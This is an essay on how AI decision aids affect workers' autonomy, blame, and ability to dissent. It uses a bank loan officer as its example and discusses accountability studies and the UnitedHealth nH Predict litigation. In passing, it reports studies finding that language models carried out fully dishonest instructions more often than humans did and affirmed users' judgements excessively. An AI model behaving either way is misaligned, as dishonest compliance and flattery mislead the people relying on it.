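In a co-decision, a person is always on record as the decision-maker, so she may be blamed too easily. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a complex system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure over which she had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that runs it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, even though a control room indicator had led them to believe that a valve had closed when it was still open.

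Devitt fears the same for soldiers who choose targets with the help of AI. She calls them "cooked apples" rather than bad ones because the military puts good people where layers of information nudge or coerce them into going along with an algorithm. When civilians die, she expects society to punish the operators and leave the people who built and deployed the system largely unpunished. Operators may also become detached from their work, or suffer moral injury from feeling responsible for what a much larger system did. Devitt proposes interviewing people about how responsible they felt for particular decisions. A bank that did this might find that its officers sign hundreds of refusals a month without regarding any of them as their own decisions.

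Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can accommodate new kinds of machine, much as people already expect different things of children, companies and strangers. His view usefully corrects the idea that nobody is responsible unless somebody controlled and foresaw everything. It helps the loan officer less, because flexible practices can also let people blame whoever is closest to the decision.

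John Danaher accepts that the gaps exist but argues that some are welcome, such as those involving tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody and whoever chooses bears a moral burden. He thinks that delegating some of these choices to machines could spare people that burden with fewer drawbacks than other ways of avoiding it. Susienka would presumably object that this gives up exactly what the affected people are owed. Even if Danaher is right, his argument can't justify making the officer sign a tragic choice that the machine has effectively made. She would carry the burden that delegation was supposed to lift, and the applicant still wouldn't get a decision from someone who had weighed what it meant for him.

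### What having to answer does to people

Philosophers usually argue for answerability on principle, but psychologists have also tested whether it changes how people use machines. In a study from 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They looked at whether students missed problems the aid didn't report, and whether they followed the aid when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Students who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors than those who didn't. A bank shouldn't expect the same benefit if it holds officers accountable only for how many files they finish.

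In an earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), those who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. This sense of accountability is close to what Westlund describes, because it concerns a demand that people make of themselves. But the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more often. Both studies are also more than 25 years old, and the cockpit aids they examined issued alerts and instructions, which are very different from a persuasive four-page assessment written by an assistant.

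Other research suggests that the audience matters. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know and who is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. If a supervisor is known to dislike overrides, people will therefore tend to give reasons for agreeing with the machine.

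People can also avoid answering for an outcome more easily when they can leave the details to a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could delegate the reporting by setting a machine's general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, which did not require telling it to lie. People who had to give the machine exact rules cheated much less than those who set a goal.

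These participants handed over the whole task, so they resemble the bank's directors more than its credit officer. A director who would never tell staff to turn away sole traders might happily approve a model designed only to make a profit, without asking how it does so. The same studies found that large language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. A human agent might refuse, or at least ask whether the director really meant the instruction, and the director would then have to answer.

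Managing such arrangements may affect people's ethics more generally. Journal of Management Studies' *Beyond Efficiency* summarises research by Guohua He and colleagues on leaders who coordinate the work of people and AI. The researchers argue that having to keep reconciling human standards, such as fairness and empathy, with efficiency and accuracy leads these leaders to see moral rules as dependent on context, which makes unethical behaviour more likely. Four studies in the United States and China, including experiments and a multi-wave field survey, supported this account. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not whether the problem is serious in any particular firm.

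The risk was greater for leaders who were comfortable with ambiguity, and the researchers suggest that firms consider this when choosing leaders for such posts. But a person who wants clear and final answers, though she may hold more firmly to her principles, may also be less willing to hear that she has made a mistake, and Westlund counts that willingness as part of being answerable. The researchers also suggest having leaders explain or document AI-assisted decisions in sensitive cases. This avoids the difficulty, but the studies did not test whether it reduces the risk.

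### Whom people hold responsible

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, all set in a bank, in which, contrary to what one might expect, people did not respond to a mistake by blaming the machine. Participants read that a team of two had processed loan applications and that an audit had found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants. The team consisted either of two people or of a person and an AI system, and the story did not show which member had made the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers put more of it on the person (or, in the human pairs, on one particular employee).

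| Experiment | Participants | Person judged | Paired with AI | Paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2, minor filing error | 602 in all | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | 601 in all | Oneself | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | 601 in all | An employee | 64 | 55 |

The second experiment also included a serious offence, falsifying clients' financial information, and the results were much the same. The finding compares two kinds of team, and doesn't mean that people always blame themselves more than the AI. In the first experiment, participants with an AI partner still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the machine. Their answers also varied more than those of participants with a human partner, so they evidently disagreed about how to divide responsibility with software. The researchers did not preregister any of the experiments,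 which leaves more room for choices in the analysis, but the same pattern appeared each time.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people blame the human partner more because they see the AI as less autonomous. In the second experiment, ratings of each partner's autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have credited the employee with more autonomy to justify the blame they had already given her.

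Even if the explanation is right, it should worry someone in the credit officer's position. Participants were comparing a person's autonomy with a machine's, and almost anyone would seem more autonomous than a machine. She may have far more freedom than a scoring model and still have too little time or information to deserve the blame for a bad refusal. The scale also let participants assign responsibility only to the two partners, not to the managers who set up the team or the firm that sold the software. If the researchers added those options, they could test whether people blame the employee because they think she decided or because she was the only human they could choose.

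## The ability to dissent from a machine's recommendation

Anyone who will be blamed for a decision has an interest in being able to disagree with it. Dissent is disagreement that a person expresses and that can affect the decision or the system behind it. If a credit officer thinks an upholsterer should get his loan but signs the refusal recommended by the system without saying so, she has only a private doubt. If she types that doubt into a comments box that nobody reads, it still isn't dissent, because it can't affect the decision or the system.

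A loan officer could dissent from a model's recommendation to refuse an applicant by overriding it and making the loan. She could sign the refusal but record her disagreement, as an outvoted judge writes a dissenting opinion. She could challenge the system itself, for instance by asking the bank to stop using the model for people with irregular incomes. Or she could refuse to take part and leave the file for someone else to sign.

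These four acts have different effects. An override gets the upholsterer his van, but the model will recommend refusing the next upholsterer too. A successful challenge would help later applicants, though probably not this one. Refusing to take part keeps the officer's name off a decision she thinks is wrong, but a colleague may sign it instead. A workplace can also permit one act and punish another. A bank might let its officers override the model on any loan and still regard anyone who criticises it in a meeting as a troublemaker.

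### The applicant's appeal

The upholsterer may have a right to contest the refusal, but that right is separate from the officer's ability to dissent and protects the upholsterer only if he uses it. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, these insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded.

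That leaves about 2.8 million denials that nobody appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest should be lower. But even if only one in ten was wrong, about 280,000 patients were wrongly denied approval. A reviewer who could disagree before the denial letter went out might have caught some of these errors.

The officer's dissent can't replace the applicant's appeal either. She and the machine may both be wrong about him, and he may be the only person who knows about his contract with the hotel.

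### The dead button

Suppose a technician disconnected the override button in January and told nobody. If the officer had pressed it, the refusal would have gone out anyway. But she never pressed it, because she read her files all year and agreed with every recommendation for her own reasons. One might say her agreement wasn't really hers, because agreeing counts for little when one can't dissent.

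Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) contains the best-known argument against the view that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide against it, Black would make him do it, perhaps by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed. Frankfurt concluded that being unable to do otherwise excuses someone only if that is the only reason he acted.

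By this standard, the officer is responsible for agreeing. She didn't know the button was faulty, so the fault played no part in her decisions. It would be different if she had discovered the fault in March and then signed everything unread because there was no point in objecting.

Her case is easier than Jones's, because the technician disabled only the button. She could still have reached a different judgement and tried to act on it. Philosophers who think responsibility requires an alternative can therefore agree that she is responsible. To remove that alternative, the software would have to detect that she was about to disagree and change her mind first.

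David Widerker and Robert Kane have questioned how such a device could predict her decision. If some earlier sign guarantees what she will decide, the example assumes her decision was already determined, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that she is responsible. If no sign guarantees it, she could still have decided otherwise. Philosophers still disagree about this objection, but the argument from the bank's faulty button doesn't depend on whether it succeeds.

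The officer's control is of a kind that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In their example, Sally is driving a car with dual controls. She steers right and her instructor lets her, but if she had tried to go left, he would have taken over and steered right himself. Sally has guidance control, because she steers the car herself, but she lacks regulative control, the power to make it go another way. Fischer and Ravizza think moral responsibility requires only guidance control. A person has it when she acts on her own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. It must lead her to recognise good reasons to act differently, in an intelligible pattern, and be capable of leading her to act on them.

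The officer had guidance control if something like the hotel contract could have led her to press the button. A colleague who would have agreed no matter what the files contained lacked guidance control, even if his button worked. He may still be to blame for letting the habit of agreeing develop.

We can also ask whether the officer is responsible for what happens to the applicant. Fischer and Ravizza discuss John, who sees a child struggling in the water and doesn't bother to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He is to blame for not trying, but they deny that he is responsible for failing to save the child. Now suppose the officer carelessly agrees to refuse a good applicant. If her click sends the refusal letter, she is responsible for the refusal, as Sally is for the car's turning right. If the software sends the letter at midnight whatever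 she clicks, she is more like John, because she was careless but couldn't have got the applicant his loan.

A person's agreement with a machine's recommendation can be her own even if disagreeing would have achieved nothing, but there are other reasons to want her to be able to disagree.

### What the bank gets from disagreement

Agreement between people and a model is evidence that the model works only if disagreement would have been recorded. Suppose a bank gives its officers a button for rejecting its model's recommendations, but the button doesn't work. After a year, the bank's records would show perfect agreement between the officers and the model, even if the officers had strongly objected to half the recommendations.

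Dissent also combines what people know separately. Suppose the model wrongly refuses traders whose income is seasonal, and each of the bank's 30 officers sees four such applicants a year. Each officer could easily dismiss four slightly odd refusals. If the officers recorded their doubts, the bank would have up to 120 objections about the same kind of applicant and would probably notice the pattern.

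Cass Sunstein argued in *Why Societies Need Dissent* (2003) that groups tend to get too little of this information. A person who dissents may face extra work or a supervisor's irritation, while most of the benefit goes to others, including those who keep quiet. Sunstein also drew on Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group unanimously give wrong answers. They went along with the group in about a third of their answers, but much less often if one other person answered correctly. An officer who objects openly may therefore make it easier for her colleagues to say what they already think.

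Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain why the kind of dissent matters. Customers or members of a declining organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit shows managers that something is wrong, but voice can also show them what it is. When exit is easy, the people who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

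Refusing to take part is a form of exit. Overriding a recommendation without giving a reason is similar in some ways, though the officer stays in her job. She avoids a bad recommendation, but the people who maintain the model learn only that she didn't want it. If she adds that the model has no field for contracts, they know what to fix.

The remaining reason for dissent is the officer's standing as a participant in the decision. People who take part in a decision owe each other some attention when they disagree. A committee member who loses every vote still has that standing if the others listen to her arguments and answer them. The officer could have it too, even if the model were so accurate that the bank was right to stop her overriding it. She would lose it if the bank discarded her objections unread, however good its lending became. Having her objections considered distinguishes her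 from someone whose signature is a formality, though it doesn't show that she governs the final decision.

### Somebody to listen

If dissent has to be able to affect something, it usually needs someone to hear it. Some people think this makes dissenting from a machine especially difficult. The officer can argue with a supervisor who tells her to refuse the upholsterer, and may learn what would change his mind, but she can't do this with a score.

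*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) makes a related point about workers whom software manages. It calls the relationship between worker and algorithm asocial, because only the worker is a social being. Workers can't come to understand an algorithm the way they would ordinarily come to understand a boss, and gig workers report decisions that they can't anticipate or easily contest. The credit officer is better placed because the model advises her rather than manages her, but it still can't respond to her objections when she disagrees with it.

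If the bank retrained its model on her overrides, the model might score the next upholsterer higher, so her overrides would count as dissent. But the retraining would not take her reason into account. She was impressed by a contract the model had no record of, and the model might instead associate her approvals with high card balances.

A chatbot seems more promising because it can discuss the hotel contract and change its recommendation, but it may give way too readily. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did. If the chatbot agrees with every objection, the officer learns little about whether hers was any good. The people responsible for the bank's lending may also never hear about her objection.

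Banks argues that human oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on the relationship between a person and a system. Professionals need to consult colleagues and work with the developers, but an apparently certain score or a convincing draft may discourage them from asking anyone else. Although the argument is mainly theoretical, it suggests that people can dissent from a machine's recommendation, but that the bank has to appoint someone to hear their objections because the machine can't.

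### Going along with a machine or a crowd

A machine also can't sneer at the officer or leave her out of the next meeting, so it might seem easier to contradict than a colleague. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch et al., 2026) adapted Asch's method to compare the two. In the study, 165 people in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. A control group answered alone. Another group joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same scripted answers. The rest heard recorded answers in a robotic voice, which they believed came from an AI system, either with or without a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors' or recorded answers went against the usual moral view.

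Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasons swayed people about as much as the human majority did, and that both swayed them more than the AI without reasons. However, they describe their main measure as the distance between a participant's answers and those of the control group. A small distance should mean that the participant resisted the influence, but they interpret it as conformity. If their description of the measure is correct, the AI without reasons swayed people more than the other two did. Each group also had only about 40 people, so finding no difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority doesn't show that they had equal influence.

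In one study, participants gave each answer aloud and then entered it on a private form. In the group with human actors, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent with an AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent with an AI that gave none. One participant asked in an interview, "what is AI going to do to me?" People evidently hid their disagreement from other people but had little reason to hide it from a machine.

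The researchers infer that people who followed the AI's reasoning had really changed their moral views. That is possible, but consistent answers a few moments apart don't show a lasting change, and some participants may have agreed with the recording anyway. One interviewee described the AI's reasons as something of a hint but felt the decision was entirely his own. If it wasn't, being able to dissent wouldn't have helped him, because he saw nothing to dissent from.

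The gap between spoken and written answers is the more useful finding for a bank, because it suggests that a private form might reveal a good deal of disagreement that officers hide from their supervisor. When officers know their supervisor expects them to follow the score, they can't openly disagree with the model without also disagreeing with her. A private form would reveal much less about officers whom the model had persuaded.

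### Staying within one per cent

The best-documented allegation of such pressure concerns the American insurer UnitedHealth. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for people who leave hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. A program called nH Predict uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay.

The news outlet STAT investigated the program in 2023. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which summarises the investigation, the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. Some employees had raised concerns that the technology was taking away their medical discretion. Former employees said they risked discipline, and possibly dismissal, if they missed the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days, according to a STAT report quoted in HEALTH CARE un-covered's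 *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care*.

A target like this leaves little room for disagreement. Suppose a member of staff has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and must meet the target across all of them. The predictions add up to 1,000 days, and she can exceed that total by only ten. If one patient needs two more weeks, she may have the formal power to approve them, but doing so puts pressure on her to send another patient home early to meet the target.

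UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), saying that it does not use nH Predict to deny care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a stay but not deny one. When they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decide using Medicare's criteria and do not rely on the program. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and to help choose when to review a patient's case, though they make the final choice of date.

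Both accounts could be partly true. Even if physicians make every denial independently, a coordinator influences which cases they see and when. If she fears missing a target, she might refer a case she would otherwise have approved. The physician would then make a real decision about a case that reached him only because she hadn't felt free to disagree with the prediction.

The families of several patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025), Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal law blocked most of their claims, but he let two claims based on their insurance contracts continue. The main question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

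The two sides then disputed whether the coordinators' performance measures were relevant to this. UnitedHealth argued that they weren't, because only physicians deny coverage. A magistrate judge disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, which requires the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined both coordinators and physicians, and on whether it designed nH Predict to supplant physicians' decisions. The order doesn't decide whether the program did determine coverage. It also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the program was introduced, though this doesn't show why the rate rose.

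No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Under the timetable set in May by *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. The documents on pay and discipline could be better evidence of whether staff were able to disagree than any policy allowing them to.

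### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

A doctor who rejects a machine's advice may also worry about how the decision will look in court. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a recommendation of the standard dose, but rejecting an unusual dose in favour of standard care gave the doctor no similar protection.

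A 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, examined a more common use of AI in hospitals. 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When an AI system had found the brain bleed, 73 per cent sided with the patient. When the AI had also missed it, 50 per cent did, and when there was no AI, 56 per cent did. For lung cancer, the corresponding figures were 79, 64 and 65 per cent. The small differences between an AI that agreed with the radiologist and no AI were not statistically significant.

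So radiologists looked worse if they had contradicted a machine that turned out to be right, but gained no clear protection from agreeing with one that was wrong. Some of the harsher judgement may be fair, because a radiologist who has seen an AI's warning has more reason to look again than one who hasn't. But participants knew how the case had ended, and may have underestimated how many of the machine's warnings are false alarms. They tended to be more lenient when they learned the machine's error rate.

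The experiment covered only missed illnesses, not cases where a radiologist followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a risky procedure, so it can't show that agreeing is always the safer choice. Participants also read a short description, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Still, a radiologist who read the results might well decide to follow up every warning, including those she was fairly sure were wrong, and a lawyer might advise her to do so.

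### Making dissent usable

To disagree for a good reason, the officer needs time to find one. She also needs information that the recommendation leaves out, such as the original bank statements and a list of factors the model doesn't use. Without that time and information, she could still override the recommendation, but she would be guessing.

Next, she needs someone to send her objection to. A supervisor who can change the result for the upholsterer may not have any influence over the model, so challenges to the system should go to someone who does. That person should have to reply. If officers hear nothing for a year, they will probably conclude that nobody is reading their objections and stop writing them. Even a reply that rejects an objection can help, for instance by explaining that the bank tested the model on seasonal traders last spring and found that it worked.

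Protecting officers from reprisal is hard because the bank can punish them without dismissing them. It might give better files or bigger bonuses to officers whose decisions match the scores. EU law on platform work protects some human reviewers from punishment for doing their job, but a reviewer may struggle to show why she wasn't promoted. Protection also has to cover honest mistakes. If the bank penalises overrides that go badly and gives no credit for those that go well, an officer does best never to override, even when she is 90 per cent sure she is right.

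Paperwork can also discourage dissent. Suppose she gets through 100 files at four minutes each, and agreeing takes one click while disagreeing requires a 15-minute report. Ten reports would take 150 minutes, and each would use the time she needs for almost four files. If the bank measures her by the number of files she finishes, she has a reason to agree whenever she is unsure. The bank could instead ask for a one-minute note on every file, whether or not she agrees. The notes would take 100 minutes in total, and disagreeing would require no more paperwork than agreeing.

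The notes on agreements might soon become formulaic. The bank could reduce this by asking for notes on a random sample of files, with the same rule for agreements and disagreements. But it would then collect fewer reasons for overrides, which are the most useful ones for improving the model. The bank might therefore sensibly accept a slightly longer form for overrides than for agreements, if it gave officers time to complete it.

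### When disagreeing is too easy

Making dissent easier isn't always an improvement. Where a machine makes better decisions than the person using it, more overrides can make decisions worse and less consistent. Having to give a reason discourages some disagreements that stem only from a bad mood, and it may also make the officer notice that the hotel contract expired last month.

Hirschman's argument suggests that a bank officer who can override any recommendation with a single click has less reason to complain about the model. She and her more observant colleagues will quietly correct the errors they notice, while applicants whose files go to less observant officers will continue to suffer from the same fault. Making overrides slightly harder might lead her to ask the bank to fix the model.

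Objections can also become too numerous to handle. If 200 officers each send one a day, the bank will receive 1,000 in a five-day week. At ten minutes each, it would need more than four full-time staff to read them. The bank would probably send everyone a standard reply, including officers whose objections are serious. Sunstein didn't think all dissent was valuable either, since a dissenter can lead a group into error as well as out of it.

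These arguments apply differently to the four acts. Recording a disagreement changes nothing for the applicant, so the bank can make it very easy and look for patterns in the records without answering each one. An override affects the applicant and the bank's money, so the bank can reasonably require the officer to give a reason, but not to get permission every time. A challenge to the system could affect thousands of people, so the bank can reasonably expect some evidence before it changes the model. But an officer who sees only her own files may not be able to supply much, so the bank should be willing to look for the rest.

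Refusing to take part is the hardest kind of dissent to accommodate, because somebody else has to do the work. If three officers in a team of four refuse to handle sole traders' applications, the fourth must take them all, and she may be the one who never questions the score. The upholsterer would also wait longer for an answer. An officer who has tried the other kinds of dissent and still thinks the system is unjust has a strong claim to be excused. The bank could reassign her without penalty, but it should find out why she asked before giving her files to someone else.

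## How the four conceptions conflict, and what each asks of managers

A bank may protect officers who object to its scoring model and still employ others who never open a file. Four hypothetical colleagues show how much a manager's judgment of an officer's autonomy depends on which conception the manager has in mind.

Anna has plenty of time and a working override button, but she signs every recommendation unread. She has never tested the model and would be ashamed if anyone found out. Beth reads each file carefully and examines her own prejudices, but the software sends out the model's answer whatever she enters, and she knows it. Clare reads every file and can override the model, but a data fault has deleted some applicants' missed payments from both the files and the model's inputs, and the bank blames her when those loans default. Dina overrides the model when she has good reasons. Her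 overrides stand, but the bank cuts her bonus for each one.

| Officer | Latitude | Reflexivity | Moral accountability | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who signs everything unread | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Beth, who cannot change the result | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Clare, who could not detect the errors | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Dina, who loses pay when she objects | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

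Anna and Clare each meet half the requirement of moral accountability. Anna deserves blame for a careless refusal, but she would have no reason of her own to give the upholsterer. Clare could explain every approval and would reconsider it if somebody challenged her, but she doesn't deserve blame for failing to spot payments that nobody could have seen. A philosopher who thinks autonomy requires answerability would choose Clare, while a manager looking for someone he can fairly blame would choose Anna.

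How much latitude Clare has depends on whether latitude requires information. She may override any recommendation, but she has no information about which ones to override. Her reflexivity is doubtful for a similar reason. She examines her reliance on the model as well as anyone could, but because of the fault she can't see the evidence that would lead her to revise it. She would still be reflective under Frankfurt's theory, which doesn't depend on how much she knows.

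Beth can defend her own judgement of a file, but it is doubtful that she is accountable for a letter the software would have sent anyway. She can dissent only if the people who maintain the model read the approvals she enters, and even then she can't change the upholsterer's result.

A £5 deduction would leave Dina's latitude almost intact, but a £5,000 deduction would remove most of it. Her objections do change decisions, but she can object only as often as she can afford to, and colleagues who see her payslip may decide to keep quiet.

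### Making one conception basic

The bank could simplify matters by treating one conception as autonomy itself and the others as means to it. Reflexivity is the strongest candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints, from autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires behind the action. By this distinction, latitude is a kind of freedom. Latitude would still be useful, because Beth may stop reflecting if doing so never has any effect. Having to answer for a decision, or hearing a colleague dissent, can also prompt reflection.

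Feminist philosophers have a similar disagreement about how a person's relationships and circumstances bear on her autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal accounts hold that they help or hinder it, while constitutive accounts hold that some of them are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana defends a constitutive account. She thinks an autonomous person must have actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of her life, so someone in slavery lacks autonomy whatever she thinks of her situation.

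Beth's case provides the strongest objection to making reflexivity basic. She would already count as fully autonomous, and the bank would owe her only whatever kept her reflecting. If a weekly seminar did that as well as a working override button, the bank could give her the seminar instead. Oshana was writing about whole lives, which rarely depend on one loan, but the objection also applies to whether Beth governs the lending decisions she signs, because no change in her thinking would give her any control over them. Making latitude basic would have the opposite fault, because Anna would then count as fully autonomous.

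Another suggestion is that all these requirements matter because they protect people from being subject to someone else's will. That explains what is wrong with Dina's penalty, which her supervisor can use to steer her, but it doesn't explain Clare's problem, which comes from a fault nobody intended.

### Requiring all four

If all four conceptions are necessary, none of the officers is autonomous. This has some appeal, since each of them lacks something important, but the standard is very demanding. If 80 per cent of officers met each requirement, and meeting one did not affect the chance of meeting another, only 41 per cent would meet all four. The standard is also of little help to managers, because it does not distinguish Dina, who needs only a fairer bonus scheme, from an officer who meets none of the requirements.

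A demanding standard of autonomy can also work against the people it is supposed to protect. The philosopher Uma Narayan defends a much thinner conception, partly to limit the state's grounds for interfering in people's choices. On her view, a normal adult chooses autonomously unless she has a serious impairment or somebody coerces her outright. A manager could use a demanding standard to argue that his officers don't govern their decisions anyway, so they would lose nothing if he took away the override button. This seems the strongest objection to requiring all four conceptions.

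The list of four conceptions may also be incomplete. *Making autonomy an instrument* (Racine, Kusch and colleagues, 2021) treats autonomy as a composite of several abilities, including voluntariness, self-control, information, deliberation and authenticity. Clare's problem is better described as a lack of information than as a lack of autonomy under any of the four conceptions.

### Separate dimensions, held in degrees

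The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination is the freedom and opportunity to make and carry out choices that matter to one's life. Self-governance is the capacity to make and carry out choices that express one's values and sense of who one is. Self-authorization means regarding oneself as having the authority to do both.

*Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie’s relational theory of autonomy* lists seven conditions on these three axes and notes that any assessment of a person's autonomy should consider her context. Self-determination requires freedom and opportunity, and self-governance requires competence and authenticity. For self-authorization, a person must hold herself accountable to others for her reasons, have attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust, and be recognized by others as entitled to decide.

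Latitude belongs mainly to self-determination, reflexivity to self-governance, and answerability to self-authorization. Dissent falls partly under self-determination, because a channel for objections is an opportunity, and partly under self-authorization, because having colleagues who take the objections seriously is a form of recognition.

*Relational autonomy* describes the three dimensions as distinct but able to affect one another, and Clare's case shows how a loss in one might lead to a loss in another. The philosopher Carolyn McLeod argues that autonomy requires justified self-trust, trusting oneself neither more nor less than one's competence warrants. If the bank keeps blaming Clare, she may come to trust herself too little. If she then relied more on the model and lost her skill at reading accounts, a fault in the data would have weakened first her self-authorization and then her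 self-governance.

*Design for Human Autonomy*, a white paper from Delft University of Technology (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025), offers a simpler division into three conceptions. Agency is the human capability to make intentional decisions. Freedom is the political requirement that people be able to choose without external interference. Responsibility is the moral demand that people be able to give reasons for their choices. All four officers have agency, even Anna, who intentionally signs without reading. Beth lacks freedom, and Anna cannot meet the demand of responsibility. The division is easy for designers to use, but an officer could have all three even as a year of recommendations changed what she values.

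The white paper also stresses that the scope of autonomy varies with the setting. It borrows two questions from the philosopher Joel Anderson, about what a person needs in order to have autonomy and what having it allows her to do. For example, a driver needs a licence, and with one she may drive wherever she likes. At the bank, an officer might have to judge fifty closed files well before she could override the model on loans of up to £20,000.

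The strongest objection to separate dimensions is that a manager still has to compare officers and decide what to change. Suppose the bank scores each officer out of ten on the four conceptions. One officer gets 10, 10, 10 and 0, with the zero for latitude, and another gets 7 on everything. Averaging puts the officer who can't change any result ahead, by 7.5 to 7. Multiplying the scores gives her zero, but then any officer with a single zero ranks the same as one who lacks everything, which was the problem with making all four necessary. If the importance of each dimension depends on context, the bank could choose weights that favour its existing arrangements.

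A better response is to keep the scores separate and set a minimum for each. Van de Poel and his colleagues call this satisficing when designers use it to balance conflicting values. The bank would have to justify its minimums, but it couldn't make up for Beth's lack of power by sending her on another course.

### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

Any minimum has to be measured, and organisations tend to pursue the measure instead of the goal. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, calls this proxy optimization when an algorithm does it. He cites a healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Measures of autonomy are proxies too, and managers can meet them without increasing anyone's autonomy.

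A manager who thinks of autonomy as latitude will give officers the right to override the model and count how often they use it. If he expects 50 overrides a year, an officer who has made 47 by December can refuse three small loans that the model approved just to reach that number. Workers may also have little of the autonomy they are promised. García-Ruiz and Rocchi (2025), in *Can Work Be Meaningful Under Algorithmic Management?*, describe how Uber told drivers "Be your own boss" while its app withheld a passenger's destination until pickup. They argue that companies talk about workers' autonomy to get the same compliance they would seek through direct control. The Delft white paper cites an older version of this argument by the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who held that managers secure control by giving workers an "illusion of choice" within tight limits.

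Managers who think of autonomy as reflexivity will give officers time to think, training, and practice without the machine. But officers may use a free hour each week to catch up with the queue, and a training certificate shows only that they attended. If the bank reserves one day a month for unaided work but supplies only salaried applicants, officers will get no practice with people like the upholsterer. Officers may also be given time to think about files but not permission to question the model's target.

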